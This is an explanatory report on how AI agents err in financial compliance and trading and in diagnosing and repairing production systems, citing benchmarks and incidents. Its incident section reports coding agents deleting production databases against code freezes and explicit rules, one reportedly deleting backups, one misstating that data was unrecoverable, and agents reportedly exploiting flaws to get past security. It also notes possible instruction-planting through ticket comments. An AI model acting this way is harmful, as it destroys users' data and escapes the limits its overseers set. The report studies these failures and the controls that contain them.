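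Errors in choosing a rule can be just as hard to see. *The Checking Problem* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must classify a client under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. A company normally counts as a professional client if it meets two of three size tests: €20 million in assets, €40 million in turnover and €2 million in own funds. In the case designed to mislead the agent, the client falls just short on all three, so it is a retail client and entitled to more protection. An agent that classifies the client as professional because it looks like a large company will get this wrong. Like the French property rule in the Larix study, this rule is simple once the agent knows it has to apply it.

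Some analysis also has to stay usable after the agent finishes. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that two agents extracted information well but often typed fixed numbers into spreadsheets where formulas belonged. Such a spreadsheet looks complete, but its valuation doesn't update when an analyst changes the growth forecast.

Ordinary code can catch many of these errors when it has something reliable to compare a number with. Companies tag the figures in their accounts with machine-readable labels for the item, period and unit. Guan and colleagues built a checker that uses a language model to prepare the inputs and fixed rules to decide whether to accept a figure. On questions based on the tagged filings, 97.0% of the checker's decisions were correct, compared with 58.0% for a language model acting as judge. On more varied questions, 76.7% of the answers the checker accepted were right, compared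 with 56.4% for the judge. The checker made no decision on about a fifth of those questions, which somebody would have to check by hand.

### How transaction reporting works

In the US, the stock exchanges and FINRA, the body that regulates brokers, run the Consolidated Audit Trail under an SEC rule from 2012. Brokers report every step in handling an order for shares or listed options, including its receipt, routing, cancellation and execution. The reports are due by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day. The system links different firms' records so that regulators can follow an order from the customer to the exchange.

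The EU has two main sets of rules for reporting trades. Under MiFIR, investment firms report completed trades to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report contains the price, quantity, buyer and seller, and identifies the person or algorithm that made the decision. EMIR covers derivatives. Both parties to a trade generally report it to a database called a trade repository, which compares the two versions.

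Regulatory reporting consists mostly of converting a firm's records into the required format. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes a system that generates EMIR reports from trade data and tests them against the official validation rules. A chatbot then helps staff fix failures, such as a missing code for the firm that submits the report. *RKEFino1* (2025) presents a language model trained on reporting rules, and notes that financial reports in machine-readable formats already have high error rates. Neither paper measures how often an agent makes mistakes in reports that a firm files. Even a published rejection rate would miss errors that the validation rules don't catch.

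### A time-zone error in 12,000 reports

Suppose a bank in Paris makes 12,000 trades on July 15 and has an agent prepare the MiFIR reports, which must give times in UTC. Paris is two hours ahead of UTC in summer and one hour ahead in winter, but the agent writes a script that subtracts one hour from every time.

One of the trades is a client's purchase of shares, shortly before the announcement of a takeover bid for the company:

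| Event | Paris time | Correct UTC time | UTC time in the bank's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client buys shares | 14:30 | 12:30 | 13:30 |
| Company announces the bid | 14:45 | 12:45 | Not in the report |

All 12,000 reports are wrong. In one, a client bought 15 minutes before the announcement, but the report records the purchase as 45 minutes after it, so a regulator looking for insider trading would miss this client.

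Format checks don't catch the wrong times. Every time has the right number of digits and the UTC marker, and none is in the future, because the bank files in the evening. Running the script again gives the same wrong times. A check against the exchange's opening hours would catch the error, since most trades from the last hour of trading would appear to have taken place after the market closed. Testing the script on one known trade from January and one from July would have revealed the fault before the bank filed anything.

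Errors like this one need a different kind of check from scattered mistakes. An agent that gets one report in 1,000 wrong at random and a script that gets the whole batch wrong on one day in 1,000 both produce an average of 12 wrong reports a day. An employee who compares 20 random reports a day with the exchange's own records would find the batch error on the day it happens, because all 20 would be wrong. The same sample would contain a random error on only about 2% of days (1 − 0.999²⁰).

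Real filings can mislead agents in similar ways. Investment managers reported values on Form 13F in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023, and in whole dollars since. An agent that applies the old rule to a new filing overstates every holding a thousandfold. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 made this kind of mistake in a table of executives' deferred pay, where it read $542 as $0.54 million.

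### Monitoring trades for manipulation

Regulators and brokers search trading records for signs of market abuse. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used only synthetic data to test language models both as monitors of trades and as traders who must obey the rules.

The monitoring test has 900 marked records, half of which belong to a manipulation. It covers five patterns:

- wash trading, or buying and selling the same shares to fake activity
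- spoofing, or placing large orders and cancelling them
- pump and dump, or driving up a price in order to sell
- churning, or repeated trading with no economic purpose
- marking the close, or placing large trades at the end of a period

The monitor receives the marked record and up to four records on each side, and classifies the marked one as manipulative or not. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, recall is the share of manipulative records that the monitor flagged, and F1 combines the two.

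| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

Suspicious trades nearby caused some of the false alarms. In one case, the manipulation was account A repeatedly buying and selling 300 shares. The marked trade was a purchase of 29 shares by account B, which then sold 39. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek flagged B's purchase as wash trading, while Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra correctly did not flag it. All three older models tested made similar mistakes. A compliance team that acted on such alerts would investigate the wrong customer.

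The models also relied on account names that hinted at a trader's role. Replacing these with neutral names lowered F1 by 8 to 18 points. The results above are for neutral names, which are closer to the account numbers in real records.

The hand-written rules look for patterns such as a large cancelled order or a quick reversal by the same account. They beat every language model on wash trading and churning, but did much worse than Kimi K3 on pump and dump and marking the close. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was trained on 900 labelled examples and beat every language model by at least 18 points. It used 17 numbers calculated from the same records, such as the size of the trade and the account's turnover. Giving the language models those numbers as well did not consistently help them.

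Logistic regression would probably do less well on real trades, where manipulators vary their orders. The same program generated its training and test examples, and gave some manipulative trades a fixed size, such as 800 shares for marking the close. Logistic regression got a perfect score on marking the close, so it may just have learned to recognise that size. The language models received no examples, and some labels depended on facts that no monitor could see, such as where a trading period ended.

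False alarms also matter more in practice than F1 scores indicate, because manipulation is rare. Claude Fable's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the innocent records. If one trade in 1,000 were manipulative, the same rates would produce about 750 correct alerts and 250,000 false ones per million trades. Logistic regression would produce about 900 correct alerts and 96,000 false ones. Real false alarms should be far fewer, since every innocent record in the test came from a scenario that contained manipulation. But a test in which half the records are manipulative can't show whether a compliance team could handle the alerts.

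### Traders that break the rules they cite

In ReguSim's simulated market, each trader starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. Its orders don't affect the price, which jumps by about 15% on the fourth day and drops by about 15% on the seventh. The trader works under one of five sets of rules. The Chinese set, for example, bans short selling, sales of shares bought on the same day, and trades more than 10% above or below the previous day's closing price. Depending on the prompt, the trader's goal is good returns within the rules, maximum profit, or profit without detection. A separate program, called the engine, checks every order and rejects those that break a rule or that the trader can't afford.

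| Trader | Orders refused | Sessions without an order | Orders refused in sessions with orders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra appears to be the most careful trader only because the sessions in which it placed no orders, over two fifths of its total, count as sessions with no refused orders. Without them, its rate of refused orders is slightly higher than Claude Fable's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left too many sessions unfinished for its average to be reliable, and Kimi K3 finished only 77% of its sessions. All three traders in the table had more orders refused when prompted to be aggressive.

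The standard prompt left out some facts, such as how many shares the trader had bought that day. But even when the models had complete information, the engine refused 7.8% of GPT-6 Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's, so missing facts probably weren't the main cause of the refusals.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, gave the clearest example of a model acting against its own analysis. Under the Chinese rules, it wrote that the price had risen 15.4% to $118.10, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. The highest legal price was $112.53, and the engine refused the order.

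This model mentioned rules, limits or compliance in 89% of its decisions. When the researchers removed the rules from the prompt, it still mentioned such terms in 84%, but the share of its orders that broke a market rule rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. How often the model mentions rules is therefore a poor indicator of whether it follows them. In another run, the prompt stated each market's rules, but the engine applied only a much looser set and accepted 305 orders that the proper checks would have refused.

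Luo and colleagues then had other models judge 256 of the older model's orders, half of which the engine had refused. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 refused orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. With the trader's explanation added, it approved 19. When the researchers also told it to check each fact against the account, it approved 2. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models. All the wrongly approved orders involved a lack of cash or shares, or too much borrowing, and a program can check for these problems exactly.

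### Order limits before language models

The engine in ReguSim resembles the automatic checks that the SEC's Market Access Rule has required of brokers since 2010. These checks block duplicate orders, orders above a credit limit, and orders with an implausible price or size. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU standard RTS 6 requires firms to test trading algorithms, apply pre-trade controls and monitor trading as it happens. These controls are restricted actions in the sense used earlier, and they apply equally to orders from a language model.

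Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows how much a firm can lose without a working cap on its total exposure. Faulty software at the US broker sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic link between its limit on total exposure and the system that sent the orders.

Pre-trade controls don't block bad investments if the orders are within the set limits. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering headlines on a single day lowered a trading system's annual return by 3.7 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7 points. In another experiment, 27% of fake news items changed an agent's trade. All the resulting orders could have been normal in size and price, and so passed the controls.

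Evidence that trading agents make money is also weak. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies in detail and found that only 47 reported transaction costs, which can wipe out the profit of an agent that trades often. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% in periods after the model's training data ended. The model may have remembered what the market did in the earlier periods.

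### What regulators say about agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists the main risks it sees in agents. They may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and they may disclose sensitive data. Their long chains of steps are hard to audit, and a badly designed reward could lead them to make decisions that hurt investors. FINRA also warns that general-purpose agents "may lack the necessary domain knowledge" for complex industry tasks.

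The test results only partly support this last warning. General models lead the Finance Agent leaderboard, so a label such as "finance" does not guarantee better work. But many of their errors involve specialist knowledge, such as which managers count towards a group's total on Form 13F.

Brokers are exploring agents for several of these tasks. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert) lists trade surveillance and trade execution among the types of agent that FINRA has discussed with firms. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's report for 2027 suggests that firms give agents narrow access, keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, record their activity in detail and decide who can shut them down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

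These are suggestions, and a firm may still let an agent trade. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses.

Banks have less specific guidance on AI agents than before. For over a decade, US bank regulators expected banks to follow SR 11-7, under which staff independent of a model's developers test its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Ren and colleagues report that in April 2026 the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, which exclude generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. The older approach fits agents badly anyway, because an agent may give different answers to the same input and a vendor can update the model after the bank has tested it.

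A bank that uses logistic regression to find suspicious trades would presumably still have to validate it under the new guidance. If the bank switched to a language model, the exclusion would mean that the guidance no longer applied, even though every language model in ReguSim was less accurate than logistic regression.

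## What goes wrong when agents diagnose and repair production systems?

Agents often find the failing part of a production system but then apply a repair that doesn't work. In a 2026 test with one problem at a time, the best agent ended 78.5% of the failures. In another test, where about 60 faults overlapped within an hour, no system repaired more than 2.4% of them in time. General coding agents, not specialised operations agents, made the best-known deletions in live systems, and each had access its task didn't need.

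### From alert to verified repair

Suppose an online shop takes $1,000 a minute in orders. At 14:00 it releases a new version of its checkout program, with a bug that opens connections to the database and never closes them. The database accepts at most 500 connections. By 14:20 the checkout program holds 480 of them, other programs often fail to connect, and half of all orders fail. An alert reports errors at the database.

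An agent that receives this alert can read logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements such as load) and traces (the path of each request through the system). The database errors began at the same time as the failed orders, so the agent may blame the database. To find the real cause, it has to count the connections each program holds and link the result to the release 20 minutes earlier. The right fix is a rollback, which returns the checkout program to its previous version.

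If the agent only reports that the database is at fault, an engineer might lose ten minutes checking it while $5,000 in orders fail. If the agent restarts the database itself, the shop might take no orders at all for five minutes, which costs $2,500 more than the fault alone would have. The restart also closes every connection, so orders recover and the evidence of the bug disappears. A check two minutes later finds nothing wrong, so the agent closes the incident, and the outage begins again 20 minutes later.

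A wrong repair causes the same delay as a wrong diagnosis, plus whatever damage the action does. If an agent replaces a shop's database with yesterday's copy, for example, the shop also loses a day of orders. A wrong diagnosis can also cause damage when engineers act on it without checking it.

The last step, verification, has to establish that the system is working again, and the fact that an alert has stopped is not enough to show this. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app that should have updated itself when a concert began. An earlier fix made the database return times as text, and a later change made the program expect another format. The mismatch produced no error message, and the program ran for 48 hours, finding no concerts and doing nothing. No monitor or test covered the feature. The feature failed again on April 2, and Meiklejohn spent the night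 on a series of failed repairs with Claude Code, a general coding agent.

### Benchmarks for repair

Engineers call this work site reliability engineering, or SRE. The main tests run a demonstration application, such as a small online shop, on Kubernetes, which keeps programs running across many machines. A test program breaks something, and the agent investigates and changes the live system. Two early tests of this kind, AIOpsLab and ITBench, appeared in 2025.

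High scores on those tests don't always reflect real repairs. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests a specialised repair agent of the same name. With GPT-4o as its model, the agent solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 in ITBench, well ahead of the agents supplied with each test. But on eight of the ITBench problems, it succeeded by restarting the failing pods (the small units in which Kubernetes runs programs). This worked because the injected faults, unlike a wrong setting or a broken disk, disappeared after a restart.

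In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, tried to close such loopholes. They built 90 problems with real defects, hid the program that injects them, and checked whether the live system had recovered. They ran each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise" (brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself). Each cell in the table gives the quiet-system figure first, then the figure with noise.

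| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Failure ended | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

The first two rows compare a specialised harness, STRATUS, with a general one, Claude Code, using the same model. STRATUS ended slightly more failures in the quiet system but far fewer with noise, and its diagnoses were worse in both conditions. Its clearest advantage was that it processed less text. It filters the logs and measurements before passing them to the model, and in the quiet system it processed little more than half as much text as Claude Code. Changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. With Kimi K2.5,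 STRATUS ended only about half as many failures in the quiet system as with Sonnet 4.6.

Sonnet 4.6 also judged the diagnoses, so its scores could favour the agents that used it. Its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, so any such bias is probably small. The repair scores don't have this problem, because a program checks the state of the live system.

In about 24% of the quiet runs, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 ended the failure after submitting a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent noticed that its first repair had failed and tried another explanation. In other runs it matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix without understanding the fault. A company might welcome such a fix during an outage, but somebody would still need to find the cause before the failure came back. Across the agents, 11% to 32% of runs with a correct diagnosis still didn't end the problem.

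### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure it had to fix. When there was noise, that anomaly was sometimes an unrelated disturbance. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was investigating.

Agents also did much worse on kinds of failure that the older tests lack. Without noise, the three agents with the stronger models correctly diagnosed and repaired 58% to 64% of failures on 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 15% to 28% on 13 problems of new kinds. The lower figures are rough because each comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code scored 28% on the new problems without noise and 49% with it, and chance is the most likely explanation for the difference.

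In one of the new problems, a disk returned occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling, and neither examined the disk in any run. The errors appeared in the application, but changing its code would not have repaired the disk.

Another problem had two causes that did harm only together. A hotel-booking application received 3,000 requests a second, abandoned any internal call that took longer than 50 milliseconds, and retried it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time slowed the calls and set off the retries. If every attempt fails, 3,000 calls a second can become 93,000 attempts, so the overload continues after the shortage has ended. Engineers call this a metastable failure. The agents reliably found the retry settings, but no agent identified both causes in any of the metastable problems. In one run, Codex found the resource limit but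 dismissed the application's settings as a side effect.

Models make similar mistakes when they diagnose failures from written incident reports. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly reported that file uploads had failed but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic between sites. The answer still scored well because the scoring method rewarded words it shared with the correct answer, such as "file upload" and "users".

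Even a correct diagnosis may be a guess. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a finding from OpenRCA 2.0, another diagnosis test, that many correct diagnoses had no support in the evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 common reasoning errors that six open models made across 48,000 simulated failures. Some of these errors predicted whether the final answer would be right. An operations team could use such a list to reject a badly reasoned diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

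Closed models can have this weakness too. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs and traces but says it still struggles to tell causation from correlation. The admission is somewhat more credible because Anthropic sells Claude to engineers for this kind of work.

The surest way to tell a cause from a coincidence is to change one thing and see what happens. In a production system, that change is also a repair attempt and carries the same risks. An agent without permission to make changes has to use differences that already exist, for example by comparing machines that received the new release with those that did not.

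### Sixty faults in an hour

Real operations teams deal with several unlabelled problems at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults over an hour into each of three applications, with about six active at once on average. Many were faulty code or settings that had passed the usual automatic tests. Every two minutes, the agent received the list of alerts so far and had 110 seconds to act. Each fault disappeared by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, and later repairs did not count.

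A system earned a third of a point for grouping a fault's alerts into an incident, another third for also naming the responsible service and component, and the last third for also repairing it. The score is the average over all faults, out of 100. A system that grouped every alert correctly and did nothing else would score 33. These are some of the results with Kimi K2.5 as the model:

| System | Faults located | Faults repaired | Harm to users, relative to no action | Score |
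|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
| Runbook (no language model) | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| RAG | 39.8% | 0% | 151% | 23.5 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 0% | 103% | 13.4 |
| Codex | 3.9% | 1.1% | 132% | 8.1 |
| OpenSRE | 20.0% | 0% | 100% | 3.7 |

Runbook, which follows a fixed table of rules such as "roll back if the error rate is high", came second among all the systems. OpenSRE, a specialised operations agent, came last. Keep-agent combines fixed rules with one call to a language model every two minutes. It differs from RAG only in using the rules, rather than the model, to group alerts. The rules raised the score by 18 points with Kimi K2.5 and by 23 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This is unusually clean evidence that one specialised part of a harness, here written as ordinary code, helps.

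The fourth column compares failed and slow requests with those in a run where nobody intervened. RAG increased them by half with Kimi K2.5 and reduced them slightly, to 93.5% of the level without intervention, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It repaired no faults with either model, so counting repairs alone would have missed both effects.

More than half of the actions by nearly every system targeted a service that was faulty at the time, but the remedy didn't work. In one case, a release pointed to a program version that did not exist, and the service needed a rollback. Keep-agent rolled it back three minutes after the fault began. When Claude Code faced the same kind of fault in another application, it identified the service but first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the test's safety layer rejected. It chose the rollback with only two minutes left, which wasn't enough time.

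These results probably understate what current agents can do. Tian and colleagues used fairly cheap models and limited each run to $8. They did not test human engineers, who might also repair few faults that vanish within minutes. A simple agent called ReAct scored 25.4 in the full test with Kimi K2.5. In shorter runs, where faults stayed until the end, it repaired half of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten and 0.6% when there were sixty. The longer time available explains part of the difference. But a company whose agent does well in single-fault tests should still expect it to do worse during a large outage.

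### Two agents that mostly read

The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses Kiro to investigate its own alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the system, which has no fine-tuned model. When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a separate agent session for it. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that fits. Its credentials for the team's cloud accounts are read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads.

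The risk depends on what the remaining 3.1% of calls can do. The agent can post to tickets and escalate problems to other teams, and the team can require approval for these steps.

In one investigation, an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. for model answers that were stopping midway. The agent posted its findings 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity, and it recommended a next step for the engineer to decide on. An agent with repair tools might have had to choose between these two explanations.

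In another case, a misleading correlation made an alarm on a new model look like a capacity shortage across the whole service. A read-only agent matched each error to the record of where its request went and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers, while the other groups had none. This suggested that quotas were uneven, and when the agent checked them, it found a hidden bug in another team's system.

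The team also admits a failure in how the agent learns. Engineers' corrections become "lessons" that the software adds to every later session. At one point, the software that collected these lessons accepted whatever text was waiting and stored raw ticket comments. A bad lesson can affect every later investigation, not just one ticket. An attacker who can write on a ticket might also be able to plant an instruction. Misleading documentation has caused errors too, and the agent now corrects the documents as well as its own notes.

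Somarouthu doesn't give an accuracy rate. The team has recorded hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, but engineers can only correct the mistakes they notice. Kiro's makers also have an obvious interest in a favourable account.

Microsoft's *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues), by contrast, argues that playbooks take too much labour to maintain, go out of date and miss rare failures. Its system instead learned from records of more than 1,300 incidents over a year. Software extracted the problems, the steps engineers took and the links between them, and built a graph of over 10,000 items. When a new incident arrives, the agent retrieves the relevant part of the graph, picks a diagnostic step, writes a read-only database query and uses the result to choose the next step. If nothing in that part of the graph fits, it searches another part.

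All of SuperDRI's tools run with the permissions of the engineer who asked for help. This stops an engineer from using the agent to reach forbidden data, but a senior engineer's permissions may be much wider than one incident requires. The agent's queries are read-only, which limits damage more than the permissions do.

On 61 incidents held back from the graph, the agent reached a mitigation in more than 90% of cases. These incidents were already over, so the figure measures how often the agent reached a remedy, not whether the remedy would have worked. On average, 2.39 of the agent's steps per incident matched something the experts had done. An archive of past incidents should help most with faults that recur, but it may also preserve old mistakes, such as restarting a service that needed a code fix.

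Several companies, like the Kiro team, specialise everything except the model. NeuBird, which sells an incident agent, pairs general models with live information about a customer's systems instead of training its own model (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). Datadog, by contrast, released a specialised SRE model, Scout 1.0.

### Three agents with too much access

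In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's general coding agent, which could change the production database. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had no separate development database to work in. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically. That change removes the agent's access to the production database, which a firmer instruction would not have done.

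In April 2026 a Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor is a general coding tool, in this case running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who published the agent's explanation. The agent had found a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to "fix" it by deleting a database volume, the storage that held the data. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours.

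The agent had a rule against destructive actions without permission, but its credentials let it break the rule. Credentials that didn't allow deletion would have prevented the loss, and so would a hosting service that kept deleted volumes for a few days. The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than the deletion itself because, like the Harvey software's account of its own errors, it may be only a guess.

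Accounts of the PocketOS case differ on two points. Crane described three months of reservations as "gone", while Mallett reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane may have been writing before the recovery. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, adds that the agent found an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key in the code, then looked for the backups and deleted them too. Crane's quoted words don't mention the key or the search for backups. Smith's article is based on an interview with the head of a security company whose product, he argues, would have stopped the incident, so these details need confirmation. If they are right, the same credential gave access to both the data and the backups.

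In the third case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had let Kiro change a live system the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the interruption affected a single service in one region of China and was caused by user error, because an engineer had broader access than they should have had.

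Monachus (2026), which publishes security advisories, calls Amazon's explanation "technically defensible but analytically incomplete". Kiro had an operator's permissions so that it could fix a bug, but that task doesn't require permission to delete a production environment. Amazon and Monachus agree that a restriction was missing but disagree about who is to blame. Monachus also reports that in March Amazon began requiring senior approval for AI-assisted code in customer-facing parts of its shop, after a run of incidents that it doesn't attribute to Kiro alone.

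The triage team's agent and the agent in the AWS outage were both Kiro. With read-only credentials, the triage team's agent could not have deleted anything, whatever it concluded about the fault. The three incidents show the danger of giving a coding agent, which needs wide freedom inside a project, credentials that also work outside it. They don't show that specialised agents are more careful, because nobody knows how many of those agents hold similar powers or how often they misuse them.

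### How STRATUS undoes a repair

Read-only access would have prevented all three deletions, but it also rules out automatic repair. STRATUS instead lets an agent change the system and reverses changes that make matters worse. Separate agents handle detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing, and the first two can only read. Before each attempt, the software records the state of the system and calculates its severity:

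severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers that set how much each kind of trouble counts. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. The software keeps the changes unless severity has risen, in which case the undo agent works backwards through a list of the changes and restores the recorded state. In one of the paper's examples, the repair agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15, and the repair agent can try something else.

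Chen and colleagues tested how much undo and retry contribute by restricting them. With both, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. It solved two when allowed only one attempt, and three when it could retry but could not undo the previous attempt's changes. Failed repairs apparently leave a system harder to fix. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the ability to undo made a difference of six problems out of 13, which is too large to ignore.

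The paper proves that severity never ends up higher than at the start of the incident. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly and that no other agent changes the system at the same time. It also covers only the system's state before and after each attempt. A customer who tries to pay while severity is at 30 still gets an error, even if the software later restores everything.

A more serious weakness is that the rule can't detect damage that the severity score doesn't measure. If an agent deleted a company's backups, no alert would sound, every machine would stay healthy and the score wouldn't change, so the rule wouldn't undo the deletion. STRATUS tries to prevent this by refusing actions that it can't reverse or replacing them with ones it can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their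 rules may not catch every destructive command.

| Action | What undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Change a service's settings | The old settings | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restart a program | A running program | Unsaved data and evidence in its memory |
| Delete a file | The file, if the software only moved it | The file, if nobody kept a copy |
| Roll a database back to an earlier state | The earlier records | Orders taken since then, without another copy |
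| Send a message, a payment or confidential data | Nothing inside the system needs restoring | The effect on whoever received it |

Noise may also limit the benefit of undo and retry, which Clark and colleagues credit for STRATUS's high repair rate in SREGym's quiet system. With noise, that rate fell by 17 points, while Claude Code's stayed the same. An unrelated disturbance during a good repair may raise the severity score and cause STRATUS to undo the repair, but Clark and colleagues did not test this. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

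### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

Boris Tane, a software developer, argues that agents should investigate every alert first, fix what they can, and wake a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. He has started a company based on this idea. His case is strongest for recurring faults. At 2:33 a.m. the Kiro agent produced a useful diagnosis before a human investigation would have begun, and a restart that a company has used safely many times doesn't need a senior engineer.

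Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects some companies to follow Tane's advice and expects it to work in many cases. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), he worries about incidents that the agents can't handle. Tane assumes the agents will then call a person, but Hochstein thinks they may keep trying and make the problem worse. Engineers who join later would have to understand both the original fault, which was already hard, and everything the agents have done to the system since. They may even have to fight agents that are still making changes.

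His argument rests on the idea that any automated controller needs to be complex to handle many different situations, but that this complexity makes its failures harder for people to understand. He adds that agents pursue their goals in ways a colleague wouldn't, and gives the example of an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. He thinks models will become harder to predict as they improve.

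The benchmarks support part of this. Tane's plan requires an agent to recognise when it can't handle a problem, but the agents in SREGym tended to settle on an early explanation and set aside evidence against it. Some of the systems in SRE-Marathon left users worse off than if they had done nothing. However, the agents in that test did not attempt many more repairs as faults accumulated. One agent's reports rose from about 4 to 36 per session, while its actions stayed rare. An engineer who took over would have had many reports to read, but would rarely have had to contend with the agent's own repairs. This is only modest reassurance, because more capable models might act more often.

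A company can reduce the risk Hochstein describes without relying on the agent's judgement. Software can call an engineer after two failed repairs and withdraw the agent's right to make changes as soon as the engineer takes over. It should also list every change the agent has made, so that the engineer can review the changes and reverse them. These limits leave Tane most of the benefit, since the agent still answers first and handles routine faults. Engineers would still get less practice, however, because agents take the easy incidents.

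AWS describes a more cautious arrangement for faults in code. Its DevOps Agent diagnoses the problem and writes a plan, Kiro turns the plan into a code change, and a person reviews the change before release. NeuBird's new product puts the agent in charge of the incident. Stevens quotes NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, as saying that the product can build and roll out a security patch "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", with the customer's approvals. Nobody can review a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval must be a rule the customer set in advance. A faulty patch could reach every machine before an engineer opens the alert.

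## Do human reviewers catch the errors that remain?

Human reviewers catch some of the remaining errors, but the share depends heavily on the task and on what they can see. In one 2026 experiment, law students checked court files against a list of requirements, with an AI assistant quoting the evidence, and found 84% of the defects. In another, paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands one at a time and stopped 14% of the dangerous ones.

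### What a reviewer needs to see

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, review a finished document, or monitor the results, and needs different information for each.

| Check | What the reviewer needs | Error that otherwise stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action's effect, and whether anyone can undo it | A routine-looking command deletes a folder |
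| Review of a finished document | The sources, including any the document doesn't cite | A memo leaves out a clause |
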